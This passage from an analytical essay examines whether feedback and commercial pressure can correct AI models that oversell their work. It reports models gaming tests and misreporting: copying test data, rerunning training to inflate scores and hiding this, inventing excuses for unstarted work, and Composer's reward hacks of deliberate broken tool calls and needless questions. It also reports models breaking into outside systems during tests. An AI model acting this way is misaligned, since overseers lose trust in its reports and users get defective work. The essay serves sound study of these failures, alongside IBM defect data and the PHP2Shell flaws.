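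The developer then gave four models a similar request 20 times each, and the models could see the test messages. Qwen3-coder copied test messages in 15 runs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Gemini disclosed the copying in two of its 11 cases and Qwen in none. After the developer pointed out the copies and asked for new examples, Qwen copied again in four cases and Gemini in one.

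This is one simple task, and two of the four models passed it, so apparent-success-seeking is evidently not universal even when cheating is easy. The test also does not measure the most important quantity, how much worse the filter would do on new messages than on those it was given. The developer proposed measuring that difference across many tasks, much as SpecBench did with held-out tests.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the much harder job of inventing a new method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the models' results with those of a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

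Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35%, but it made training much slower, and some of the gain came from changes outside the task.

Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so the best of many runs looks good even if the method does nothing. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the mean. Records of the models' reasoning show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its final write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures. Sol did not mention its reruns in its write-up. Both models also presented their methods as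 more original than they were.

Epoch AI's study shows both a lack of skill and overselling. The models lacked the skill to find a good method, but they didn't need more skill to report the reruns, since they knew what the reruns did. Owen and Bye are more cautious and leave open whether the models were cheating intentionally, confused or just inconsistent. The study covers one task and did not examine how the models had been trained, so it can't show what caused the overselling.

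The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models. This knowledge improved the results but did not make the write-ups reliable. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but its write-up did not mention that the work was based on an existing method. Fable 5.1 tried the method, dropped it after several bad results, and presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little.

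A larger study suggests that such problems are common in AI-written research. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that researchers examined 135 papers by AI agents and found integrity defects in 114. None of the papers met all the scientists' criteria, and the study highlighted the limits of checking only the finished manuscript. For example, only someone who reads the agent's records can see a rerun that the agent left out of the paper.

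### Forecasts and newer models

For tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be much less of a problem within a year (by April 2027), and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone by then. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree about what is good. He expected commercial pressure to help mainly with faults that customers notice.

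Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 a few days after the post and said the model had improved on many of these behaviours. One commenter confirmed that it left less work unfinished. The commenter had also heard from one of Anthropic's suppliers of training tasks that Anthropic had issued new rules against some of the behaviours at least a month before the post. If that is right, Anthropic also thought its training tasks were part of the cause.

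The model's system card, in which the developer describes its tests of the model, is less favourable. According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, when Opus 4.7 was not told to avoid cheating, it tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that had no honest solution, the same rate as Opus 4.6. When the instructions told it not to cheat, the rate was 12.5%, compared with 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

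The same system card describes incidents with Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) discusses one in which the model found that a server was broken and then used the server's data to contradict a colleague. A commenter on Greenblatt's post quoted another, in which the model had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. This is active concealment, so it fits the strong version better than most of what Greenblatt saw. However, the incidents came from various versions of the model and may not reflect how the final one behaves.

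Later system cards are also mixed. OpenAI acknowledges in its card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model sometimes cheats, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low in July 2026, but that rating is about how dangerous the model is, and a model that is safe in that sense could still exaggerate what it has done.

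System cards may also miss problems for the same reason test suites do. Developers work to improve the measures they report, and Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic overfitted to its own measures, since its cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led him to expect better behaviour. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe some misalignment was. Models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic attributed a later improvement to better training environments, but warned that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. That explanation supports the view that training causes some misbehaviour, although breaking into a computer system is very different from overstating what a refactoring job achieved.

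The 45% forecast now looks too optimistic, at least for research. The four models in Epoch AI's main tests all came out after Greenblatt's post, and all presented their work misleadingly. The 70% forecast could still prove right, because it requires only a large improvement, and Opus 4.7 made some progress on unfinished work.

Even if both forecasts come true, models might produce convincing research that is wrong. Wei Dai made this point in the comments on Greenblatt's post, distinguishing models that don't try hard from models that do but make innocent mistakes. People can notice a lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks, so developers have a chance to fix it. But a model that tries its best may still produce wrong solutions to hard problems that look right both to people and to the model itself. Dai thinks these mistakes could be the more serious danger because they are harder to notice.

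Lack of skill is still a problem in the newest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. If such a model stopped overselling its work, its wrong analyses would no longer contain the invented excuses or unexplained gaps that might make a reviewer suspicious. Asking the model about errors would not help either, because it would not have detected them.

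## Cursor's Composer: a model trained on its users' reactions

Greenblatt could complain about the work he got from Claude, but a complaint changes a model only if the developer trains on it. The main counterargument to the claim about long tasks is that developers have good reason to train on complaints. Bad work fails when people use it. Users then complain or switch to a competitor, and a developer who wants to keep them finds the cause and corrects the model. Customers far outnumber testers and run software in ways no tester thought of. They also supply information from outside the training record, which Moya and colleagues proved a developer needs. If this works, training eventually rewards real results, however little the first check examined.

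Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, comes closest to putting this into practice. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) describes how the company retrains its own model, Composer, on its users' reactions. SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. In November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product is now called Grok Build.

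### A new version every five hours

Developers mostly train coding models in simulated environments, as the Qwen Team did. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate the user and leaves the model no simulation to exploit. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano said that models sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there to get a better reward.

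Each cycle of live training has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer.
2. It turns the users' reactions into rewards and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters.
3. It runs the new version on its own tests to make sure nothing has become significantly worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

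The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that the sessions come from the version in training or one very close to it. Training on sessions from older versions would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Users' reactions are also noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them.

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests the next edit as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept or reject. A suggested edit is usually short enough to read before accepting it, but an agent's work is often too long for that. Cassano said that for Composer, Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output, but he declined to discuss the reward signal in detail.

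Live training is also added late, to a model already trained on simulated tasks. Cassano explained that it can't produce a good model from scratch, because people stop using a bad one and then give no feedback. The same thing presumably happens on a smaller scale with a good model, when frustrated users leave. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provided infrastructure for the training, added that simulated training can compare 16 or 128 attempts at the same task. Live training gets only one attempt per request, so it is harder to tell whether a bad reaction reflects poor work or a difficult request.

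### What improved

Cursor tested the retrained Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions. Code from the retrained model stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3%.

The company was reporting on its own product, and it gave no starting rates, number of users or margins of error. It also didn't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 80% of edits had stayed in place before, a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to about 82%.

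None of the three measures directly tests whether the work was sound. An edit with an unnoticed defect stays in the project just as a sound edit does. A user who believes a misleading report has no reason to send a dissatisfied message. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study, for example, rated a deceptive chatbot highly until they learned the truth. Faster responses could come from better work or from less checking. The figures are still reasonable evidence that live training can reduce the faults users notice straight away, which is part of what the counterargument claims.

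### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks that appeared during live training. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a negative reward.

Broken calls could become more likely without being rewarded. Negative rewards reduced the probability of Composer's ordinary failed attempts, and some of that probability shifted to broken calls because nothing made them less likely. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls in training as negative examples.

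In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. If a good edit scores 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0, for example, an edit with a 40% chance of being good scores −0.2 on average, so asking is better. This remains true however many questions the user has already answered. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate stabilised.

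This hack could even have improved one of the published measures, the share of edits that users keep. If Composer makes 80 safe edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%, they keep 80% overall. If it stops making the risky edits, the share rises to 90%, although users get less done. Greenblatt has seen similar behaviour in models that skipped the parts of a job where they were likely to fail.

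### When a hack becomes a bug report

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that the company can use to improve its training. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

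That "if" assumes the reward captures what users want, but the worry about long tasks is that it leaves something out. Both hacks improved Composer's reward, so the reward alone could not have exposed them. Staff noticed the needless questions because they were tracking how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues do not say that a user's complaint led to either discovery, although the questions probably annoyed users.

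Monitoring of this kind also works without live users. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated training in which staff saw the model begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. They sometimes added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two later examples from artificial tasks, both found with AI monitoring tools. In one, the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a programming interface.

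The bug-report claim therefore holds for failures that users notice or that show up in a metric somebody monitors, such as a sharp drop in edits. A faulty backup routine that nobody has run yet produces no complaint, and the edit containing it counts as one the user kept.

### Four conditions for later correction

For later feedback to correct the reward for a particular piece of work, four things have to happen:

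1. The defect appears, so that a person or a program can see something go wrong.
2. It appears before the developer settles the reward.
3. Someone traces it to the work that caused it.
4. It costs the model more than the defective work gained.

Users usually meet the first condition for anything they do every day, but much less often for a full disk or a rare combination of inputs, which most of them may never encounter.

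Composer's short cycle causes trouble with the second condition. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A defect that appears the following week can lead to a complaint, but by then the company has released many new versions. Failure records from IBM show that some software defects take years to appear.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Cassano said the training cycle will eventually have to lengthen too. Cursor expects user feedback to become less frequent but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That seems right for judging whether the main feature works. But a user who judges an afternoon's work at once will probably examine a smaller share of it, which is the fall in coverage that the argument predicts.

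Tracing also gets harder as attempts get longer. In its simulated training, Composer 2 gets one final reward for everything it writes during an attempt, including the summaries of its work that it writes when it runs short of space. This teaches it to write useful summaries, but Cursor acknowledges that when an attempt runs to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the final reward is a noisy guide to where something went wrong. One bad tool call among hundreds barely affects that reward.

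For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, Cursor inserts a hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to respond the same way without the hint. This solves the tracing problem once somebody knows where the mistake is. The error message shows where the model called a missing tool, but no such message marks the place where it left out code to handle a full disk.

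Another Cursor product could help trace defects that appear after release. In September 2026, Lalkaka's *Bots for the last mile* announced a bot that follows a code change into live use, flags anything that gets worse and acts to restore the software to a healthy state. If a developer used these findings as rewards, some failures in live use would lower the reward for the work that caused them. This would work best for failures that begin soon after a change, since a fault that appears months later has many more possible causes.

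The fourth condition depends partly on how much extra effort sound work takes. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a penalty for effort in the simulated training:

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)].

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty always rises with effort, but ever more slowly. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, for example, the first three units of effort add 2 to the penalty, while three more units after the first 99 add only 0.3. Extra care therefore adds less to the penalty on a long task than on a short one. This weakens the premise that long tasks favour hasty work, though careful work still incurs a larger penalty if it takes more effort.

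### How much correction is enough

The 100-part job shows how often later feedback has to work. With two parts inspected, hasty work passed 90.2% of the time, while careful work earned its reward 80% of the time because it sometimes overran its budget. Suppose the developer later withdraws the reward from a share t of the hasty attempts that passed, after tracing a defect to them in time. Careful work then earns more on average if

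0.902 × (1 − t) < 0.80, which means t > 1 − 0.80/0.902, or about 11%.

The table below again starts with hasty work at 10% of attempts.

| Share of passing hasty attempts that later lose their reward | Average reward for hasty work (careful work earns 0.80) | Hasty share after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 55% |
| 5% | 0.86 | 31% |
| 10% | 0.81 | 13% |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.4% |

This supports the counterargument, because the developer can miss almost nine in ten defective jobs and still favour careful work. Each hasty job contains five defects, and it loses the reward if any one of them is traced in time. If the defects are traced independently, a chance of about 2.4% for each is enough.

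The threshold is higher for work with fewer defects. A hasty job with a single defect passes the two-part inspection 98% of the time, so the developer has to trace that defect in about 18% of the jobs that pass. Later feedback is therefore much better at correcting generally sloppy work than work with one well-hidden defect.

The shares of jobs that meet the first three conditions multiply. If half of all defective jobs show a fault, half of those show it in time, and the developer traces half of those, 12.5% of defective jobs lose their reward, which is just enough to stop hasty work from spreading. If each share is 40%, only 6.4% lose it, and hasty work continues to spread. If a traced defect removes only half the reward, the developer has to trace about 23% of defective jobs.

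Mistaken complaints also raise the threshold. Users may reject sound code because they have changed their minds or misunderstood it. If careful work loses 5% of its rewards this way, the developer has to trace defects in about 16% of the hasty attempts that pass.

Nobody outside Cursor can say what t is for Composer, and the company may not know either. Estimating it would mean auditing a random sample of edits that users kept, finding the defective ones and checking how many had lost their reward. Counting complaints would miss the defects that nobody reported.

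### Whether commercial pressure is enough

Customers can also put pressure on a developer without identifying any defect. Ronny Fernandez, who wrote the notice recommending Greenblatt's post to LessWrong readers, began by summarising the case against relying on this pressure. On that argument, AI companies mostly fix problems their customers can point to, but apparent-success-seeking is worst where customers can't tell that anything is wrong.

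Fernandez thought this effect was real but still expected some market pressure against it. If he switched to a model without the problem, his apps might become more pleasant to use and easier to work with. He would probably notice the improvement even if he couldn't say what had changed.

This is a good point, because a customer can switch models without knowing which routine was faulty, so the tracing condition doesn't have to be met. But Fernandez also called the pressure in these cases relatively weak and saw that as a reason to work on the problem directly. Anyone who thinks market pressure is enough has to go further than he did and assume that customers' general impressions reflect hidden quality, that a better model is available, and that the developer who loses the customers can work out what to change.

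A developer could get some of this information by giving two groups of customers different models and comparing how many are still customers after a year. The comparison would reflect defects that took months to appear, and the developer wouldn't have to trace them. But each group would have to stay with one model, or at least one training method, for the whole year. Cursor's five-hour cycle makes it difficult to keep a group on one version, but not on one training method.

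In the Redwood Research post that Fernandez was responding to, Greenblatt expected companies to fix the problems that are easiest to notice and measure fairly quickly, but was "somewhat skeptical" that commercial incentives alone would fix the rest. Overall, he thought these incentives would not solve the problem but "might help a bunch". He and Fernandez therefore differ little, since both expect commercial pressure to improve models but to work less well on faults that customers can't identify.

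Greenblatt's doubts partly reflect his focus on safety research and other work on which experts disagree. A company might improve its models by collecting better data on commercially important tasks that are fairly easy to check, but this might do little for such research. His argument leaves more room for commercial pressure to improve models' work on ordinary software, where customers eventually run into many of the faults.

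### Rewards that wait longer

Developers could respond to defects that appear late by delaying the reward or revising it when new evidence arrives. Greenblatt warned that, depending on how they set the rewards, this could also teach models hacks that fool people for longer and longer and survive more and more scrutiny. He described this as one possible future, and thought capable models were more likely to produce sloppy work that looks good. The blatant hacks he had seen did not survive even a little scrutiny.

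In an analysis for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen expects that models that pursue reward will often focus on the short term and not account for being caught eventually, which makes their misconduct easier to notice. That could change if developers penalised misconduct they discovered later. But he also lists long-term measurements as a possible way to get better work from such models.

The 100-part example shows how both can be right. Suppose 89% of attempts are careful, 10% are hasty with ordinary defects, and 1% are hasty with defects that take longer to appear. Two parts are inspected, and both kinds of hasty work pass equally often. Later feedback removes the reward from 25% of the passing work with ordinary defects, but from only 5% of the passing work with defects that take longer to appear.

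| | No later feedback | With later feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All hasty work after 20 rounds | 58% | 4.6% |
| Hasty work with slow-appearing defects after 20 rounds | 5.2% | 4.2% |
| All hasty work after 100 rounds | over 99.9% | 92% |
| Hasty work with slow-appearing defects after 100 rounds | 9.1% | 92% |

After 20 rounds, later feedback has removed most of the defective work. Even work whose defects are slow to appear is slightly rarer than it would have been without that feedback, but it now makes up nearly all the defective work that remains. It still earns more reward than careful work, so it keeps spreading and reaches 92% of attempts after 100 rounds. A developer who looked only at early complaints would see a large improvement and might conclude that the problem was solved.

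If the developer can also trace more than about 11% of the slow-appearing defects, however, careful work earns more than either kind of hasty work, and both hasty kinds decline. Longer-run rewards are therefore useful, but they have to cover most of the ways a defect can stay hidden, or training shifts towards the defects they miss.

Later rewards also work less well if the model can influence the evidence, as Farquhar and colleagues warned. Composer's broken tool calls kept likely failures out of the training data, although they had nothing to do with concealing defects in code. A developer can limit this influence by having another system keep the error logs and by auditing a random sample of old work, including work that nobody has complained about.

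## How long defects stay hidden: IBM's failure records and the PHP flaws of 2026

Later feedback can lower the reward for defective work only if the defect appears before the developer finalizes the reward, and Cursor finalizes Composer's rewards within hours. Whether that is too soon depends on how long ordinary defects take to appear. Some of the most detailed records of those delays come from IBM.

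### Defects that fail once in 5,000 years

In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams asked whether IBM's customers should install fixes for known defects before those defects caused trouble. The answer depends on how often each defect would cause a failure if left unfixed. Adams examined several years of failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used products, and treated failures as random events with a different average rate for each defect. Cobb and Mills summarise his data in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (1990), in which the defects fall into eight groups by how often they cause a failure.

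| Average time before one user meets the defect | Share of defects | Share of the failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two rarest groups contain 61.6% of the defects but cause only 2.9% of a typical user's failures. The two most frequent groups contain 1.4% of the defects and cause 53.7% of the failures. The pattern is nearly the same for all nine products, with the rarest group making up 31.2% to 34.3% of each product's defects.

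A single user would almost never encounter a defect from the rarest group, but many users together can. If one user would take M years on average to encounter a defect, the chance that it has caused at least one failure after U years of combined use is 1 − e^(−U/M). When M is 5,000, the chance over one year is 0.02% with one user, 18% with 1,000 and 86% with 10,000. The same formula gives the following results for all eight groups.

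| Combined years of use | Defects that have caused at least one failure | Share of a typical user's failures that come from those defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 62% |
| 100 | 19% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 99.9% |

The defects that cause failures most often therefore surface first, and users' impressions of the software improve much faster than the software does. Suppose 100 customers use a product for a year and the developer then fixes every defect they ran into. The product would then fail about an eighth as often as before but still contain four fifths of its original defects.

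Adams concluded that preventive fixes helped mostly by removing a small number of defects that caused frequent failures, which users found early in a product's life. Once a product had seen some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off leaving most newly found defects alone until they caused a problem, because installing a fix took effort and could introduce new errors. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix something else. Customers can therefore have good reasons not to press for the removal of rare defects, which limits how much commercial pressure can do to get them removed.

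### Days for sloppy work, months for a single defect

In the 100-part job, hasty work left five defects, and the developer had to trace at least one of them in about 11% of the hasty jobs that passed. If defects appear at the rates in Adams's IBM data and the developer traces every failure, reaching that 11% takes about four years of combined use, or 15 days with 100 users. If hasty work leaves only one defect, the developer has to trace it in about 18% of jobs, which takes 100 users about eleven months. In five hours, the length of Composer's training cycle, 100 users would meet about one in 2,000 of the defects.

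The true delays could be shorter or longer. Freshly written code probably fails sooner than IBM's products, which IBM had tested before release, presumably removing many of the frequent defects. But each of Composer's edits goes into a separate project that may have only a few users, whereas IBM's customers all ran the same products, so defects in Composer's edits could take longer to appear. Adams also worked from failure reports, so his data may leave out defects that nobody had encountered.

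Cobb and Mills used the data to argue that testers should sample the ways customers use a program instead of trying to exercise every path through it. They calculated that each fix found this way does 21 times as much for reliability. Users' reactions work as a test of the same kind, since people report the failures they often meet. This kind of testing makes sense when the harm a defect does depends on how often it occurs by chance, but it makes less sense for security flaws, because an attacker who finds a rare input that triggers one can send it as often as he likes.

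### The PHP flaws

PHP is a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell. David explains in *Check Your PHP Version* (2026) that the flaws let attackers run code on a web server without logging in.

TWiT.tv's *Major PHP Vulnerability* (2026) dates the exposure of PHP's default settings to 2012, so every release for 14 years was open to attack. Cross's *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the underlying bug more loosely as a decade old.

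Under Adams's model, such a long delay is unusual. If a million servers ran software with an ordinary 5,000-year defect, one of them would fail about every two days. PHP runs on millions of servers, so a lack of users cannot explain the delay. The likely explanation is that ordinary visitors never send the input an attack requires, so the flaws caused no failures that anyone recognised as serious.

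According to David, the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, said that a developer found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024 and that the fix then stalled for months. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the issue before it became public. They apparently did not think anyone could exploit it.

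The security company Quarkslab also audited PHP in 2024. It spent two months on manual code review, dynamic tests and a check of PHP's cryptography, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). Because their budget was limited, the auditors concentrated on the most critical parts of the code. Both flaws remained in PHP for another two years.

In August 2026, researchers using AI models showed how dangerous the flaws were. Cross reports that Wiz, a security company that helped disclose them, said the newest models made it much easier to turn the old bug into a working attack. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI found the flaws before attackers did. OpenAI sells such models and benefits from this account. The account is also incomplete, because a person had seen the first signs of at least one flaw two years earlier, and the AI-assisted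 work established how serious it was.

Many website operators, including government agencies and media organisations, took their services offline as a precaution while they installed the fixes. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, notes that these shutdowns do not show that anyone had hacked the sites, and that AI also helped defenders test the fixes. Attackers had started trying to use the flaws shortly before the fixes came out. The threat-tracking service OffSeq lists confirmed attacks, including some on Palo Alto Networks devices, and says that millions of servers remained vulnerable after the release.

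A separate case suggests that PHP2Shell was not an isolated case. In May 2026, the security firm Calif published a 21-year-old PHP flaw that it had found by pairing AI models with human experts. In *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*, Ryan A. (2026) traces the flaw to a function that converts stored text back into data.

The PHP cases support both sides. Those who doubt that later feedback is enough can point out that serious defects went undetected for 14 and 21 years in software that much of the world depends on. Their opponents can answer that AI auditing found them without waiting for a failure, and that it keeps improving. But nobody had trained PHP's human programmers against an AI auditor, so the cases are little evidence of what an auditor would find in the work of a model that had learned to pass its inspections.

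### What happens to AI-written code

PHP's flaws are extreme cases. For ordinary defects in AI-written code, the best evidence comes from public software projects, whose version histories record every change. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (*Debt Behind the AI Boom*, 2026) studied about 302,600 changes by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 projects. They ran automatic code checkers before and after each change to see which problems it had introduced, then looked for the same problems in the latest version of each project.

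Liu and colleagues tracked 464,900 problems, of which 22.7% had not been removed. Age made little difference, with 21.3% of problems less than three months old remaining, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers remove most such problems either fairly soon or not for a long time, although the older and newer problems also came from different changes and projects.

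These figures probably make correction look more effective than it is for serious defects. About 89% of the problems were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but often do no immediate harm. A problem also counted as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the code for another reason. Automatic checkers find only faults that someone has written a rule for, so a missing feature or a misunderstood requirement would rarely appear in the data. The study also had no human baseline.

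*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared changes made by AI agents with changes made by people. Human reviewers and an AI judge, whose positive verdicts were right 90% of the time, looked for later changes that directly fixed something an earlier change had introduced. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' 2,012 accepted changes needed such a fix, against 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes came in the first week. An Australian manufacturing research centre funded the work under a project on AI factory management.

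The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes. This is encouraging because developers can, in principle, train an agent against defects it can fix. But the study did not capture fixes that took more than 30 days, which by Adams's figures would include the fixes for most of the rare defects.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed code for longer, tracking the lines that agents and people added to 182 projects over about a year. Agents' lines changed about as often as human lines overall, but more of the changes to agents' lines were bug fixes. By 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. Bug fixes came fastest in the first few weeks for both kinds of code. The gap between them opened early and then stayed roughly constant.

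In projects that accepted more changes without review, people and agents changed AI-written lines more often relative to human-written ones, for repairs or other reasons. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of unreviewed changes was associated with about a 6% increase in this relative rate. This is only a correlation, and projects that skip review probably differ in other ways.

The size of the difference between AI and human code depends partly on how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reran five published designs on one dataset of 2,802 accepted contributions to 215 projects. They found that Xia and Miller's result about repairs depended on the method used to decide why a line had changed. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgments (a score of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement), while language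 models scored 0.69 to 0.72. Xia and Miller combined rules with a language model and reported a score of 0.94, but on only 100 changes.

Rahman and colleagues also found that code stayed unchanged longer than human code when it came from agents that a developer directs and supervises to varying degrees, mostly GitHub Copilot. For Devin, which works more independently, they found no reliable difference within projects. Unchanged code can still be flawed, though. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests, often for problems that cause no failure. Cursor's measure of how much code users keep has the same weakness.

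Together, these studies make it likely that AI-written code needs somewhat more repair than human code, and that much of this repair happens quickly. They do not show that training caused the difference, because they compare agents with people rather than the same agent before and after training. They also count repairs rather than defects, so the human and AI repair rates could be equal even if AI-written code had more undiscovered defects.

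### Defects that cause no failure

A crash shows the user that something is wrong, but other defects stay hidden until somebody looks for them. The examples below suggest how much this matters. They are individual cases chosen for their clear histories, so they do not show how long discovery typically takes.

| Defect | What an ordinary user sees | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot used a constant that it had never defined | An error when the code runs | Three weeks |
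| Devin used a variable that did not exist | An error when the code runs | 42 days |
| Devin set no time limit on a request to another website | Nothing, unless the other site stops responding | Over a year, and still there when Liu and colleagues checked |
| The "Mislead Humans" experiment cut off most of each passage | Normal-looking results | From 2024 to 2026 |
| PHP2Shell | Nothing, unless someone attacks | Up to 14 years |

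The field data on security loosely fit this pattern. Xia and Miller found that agents' code produced 1.51 times as many serious security warnings per line as human code. But the rate of security fixes was only 1.20 times as high, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (the confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.75). Perhaps people had not noticed many of the extra weaknesses, although a warning from an automatic tool does not always indicate a real one.

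Wrong research conclusions are even harder to expose. The code for the "Mislead Humans" experiment ran without errors and produced a plausible result, which other researchers cited. Chandna and colleagues found the experiment's faults after rerunning the code. They would probably have missed the shortened passages if they had only read the paper.

Thousands of readers add almost nothing to the chance of finding a mistake in an analysis if none of them repeats it. The IBM figures are therefore too optimistic for research, where readers rarely rerun the work the way customers run a program.

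### Training cycles and cheaper audits

Composer's five-hour training cycle is too short to use most of the repairs in the field studies, even those that arrive in the first week. A developer that trains a new model every few months could use many of them. Version histories show which earlier change introduced the line that a repair altered, so Xia and Miller's method could supply part of a delayed reward, at least for projects that record which agent wrote each change. Neither schedule is long enough for a flaw like PHP2Shell, which would surface long after the model that wrote it had gone out of use.

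An audit can find a defect before it causes a failure, and even a mediocre auditor can change which work earns more reward. In the 100-part job, suppose an AI auditor examines a random quarter of the jobs that passed and notices each defect half the time. It finds at least one of the five defects in 97% of the hasty jobs it examines, so about 24% of all hasty jobs that passed lose their reward. That is roughly twice the 11% needed for careful work to earn more. If hasty work leaves only one defect, the same auditor catches 12.5% of the hasty jobs that passed, which is below the 18% needed in that case. The developer would have to audit about 37% of the jobs that passed to reach it.

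Sandle argues in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox* (2026) that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. This is a serious problem for website operators, who have to install every fix, and for volunteers who maintain software. It matters less in training, where the developer can discard defective work and withhold the reward for it. Easier discovery therefore helps training more than it helps people who depend on old software.

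The PHP flaws were also especially well suited to AI. A working attack proves that a security flaw is real, so the researchers did not have to trust the model's opinion. An auditor can prove some other defects in the same way, for example by supplying an input that makes a program crash. But it cannot demonstrate in this way that a research design is weak or that a program will be hard to change. The auditor then has to judge, and it may raise the reward for flawed work by missing a defect or lower the reward for sound work by reporting a false one. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample of the problems their automatic tools had reported, about 14% were not real.

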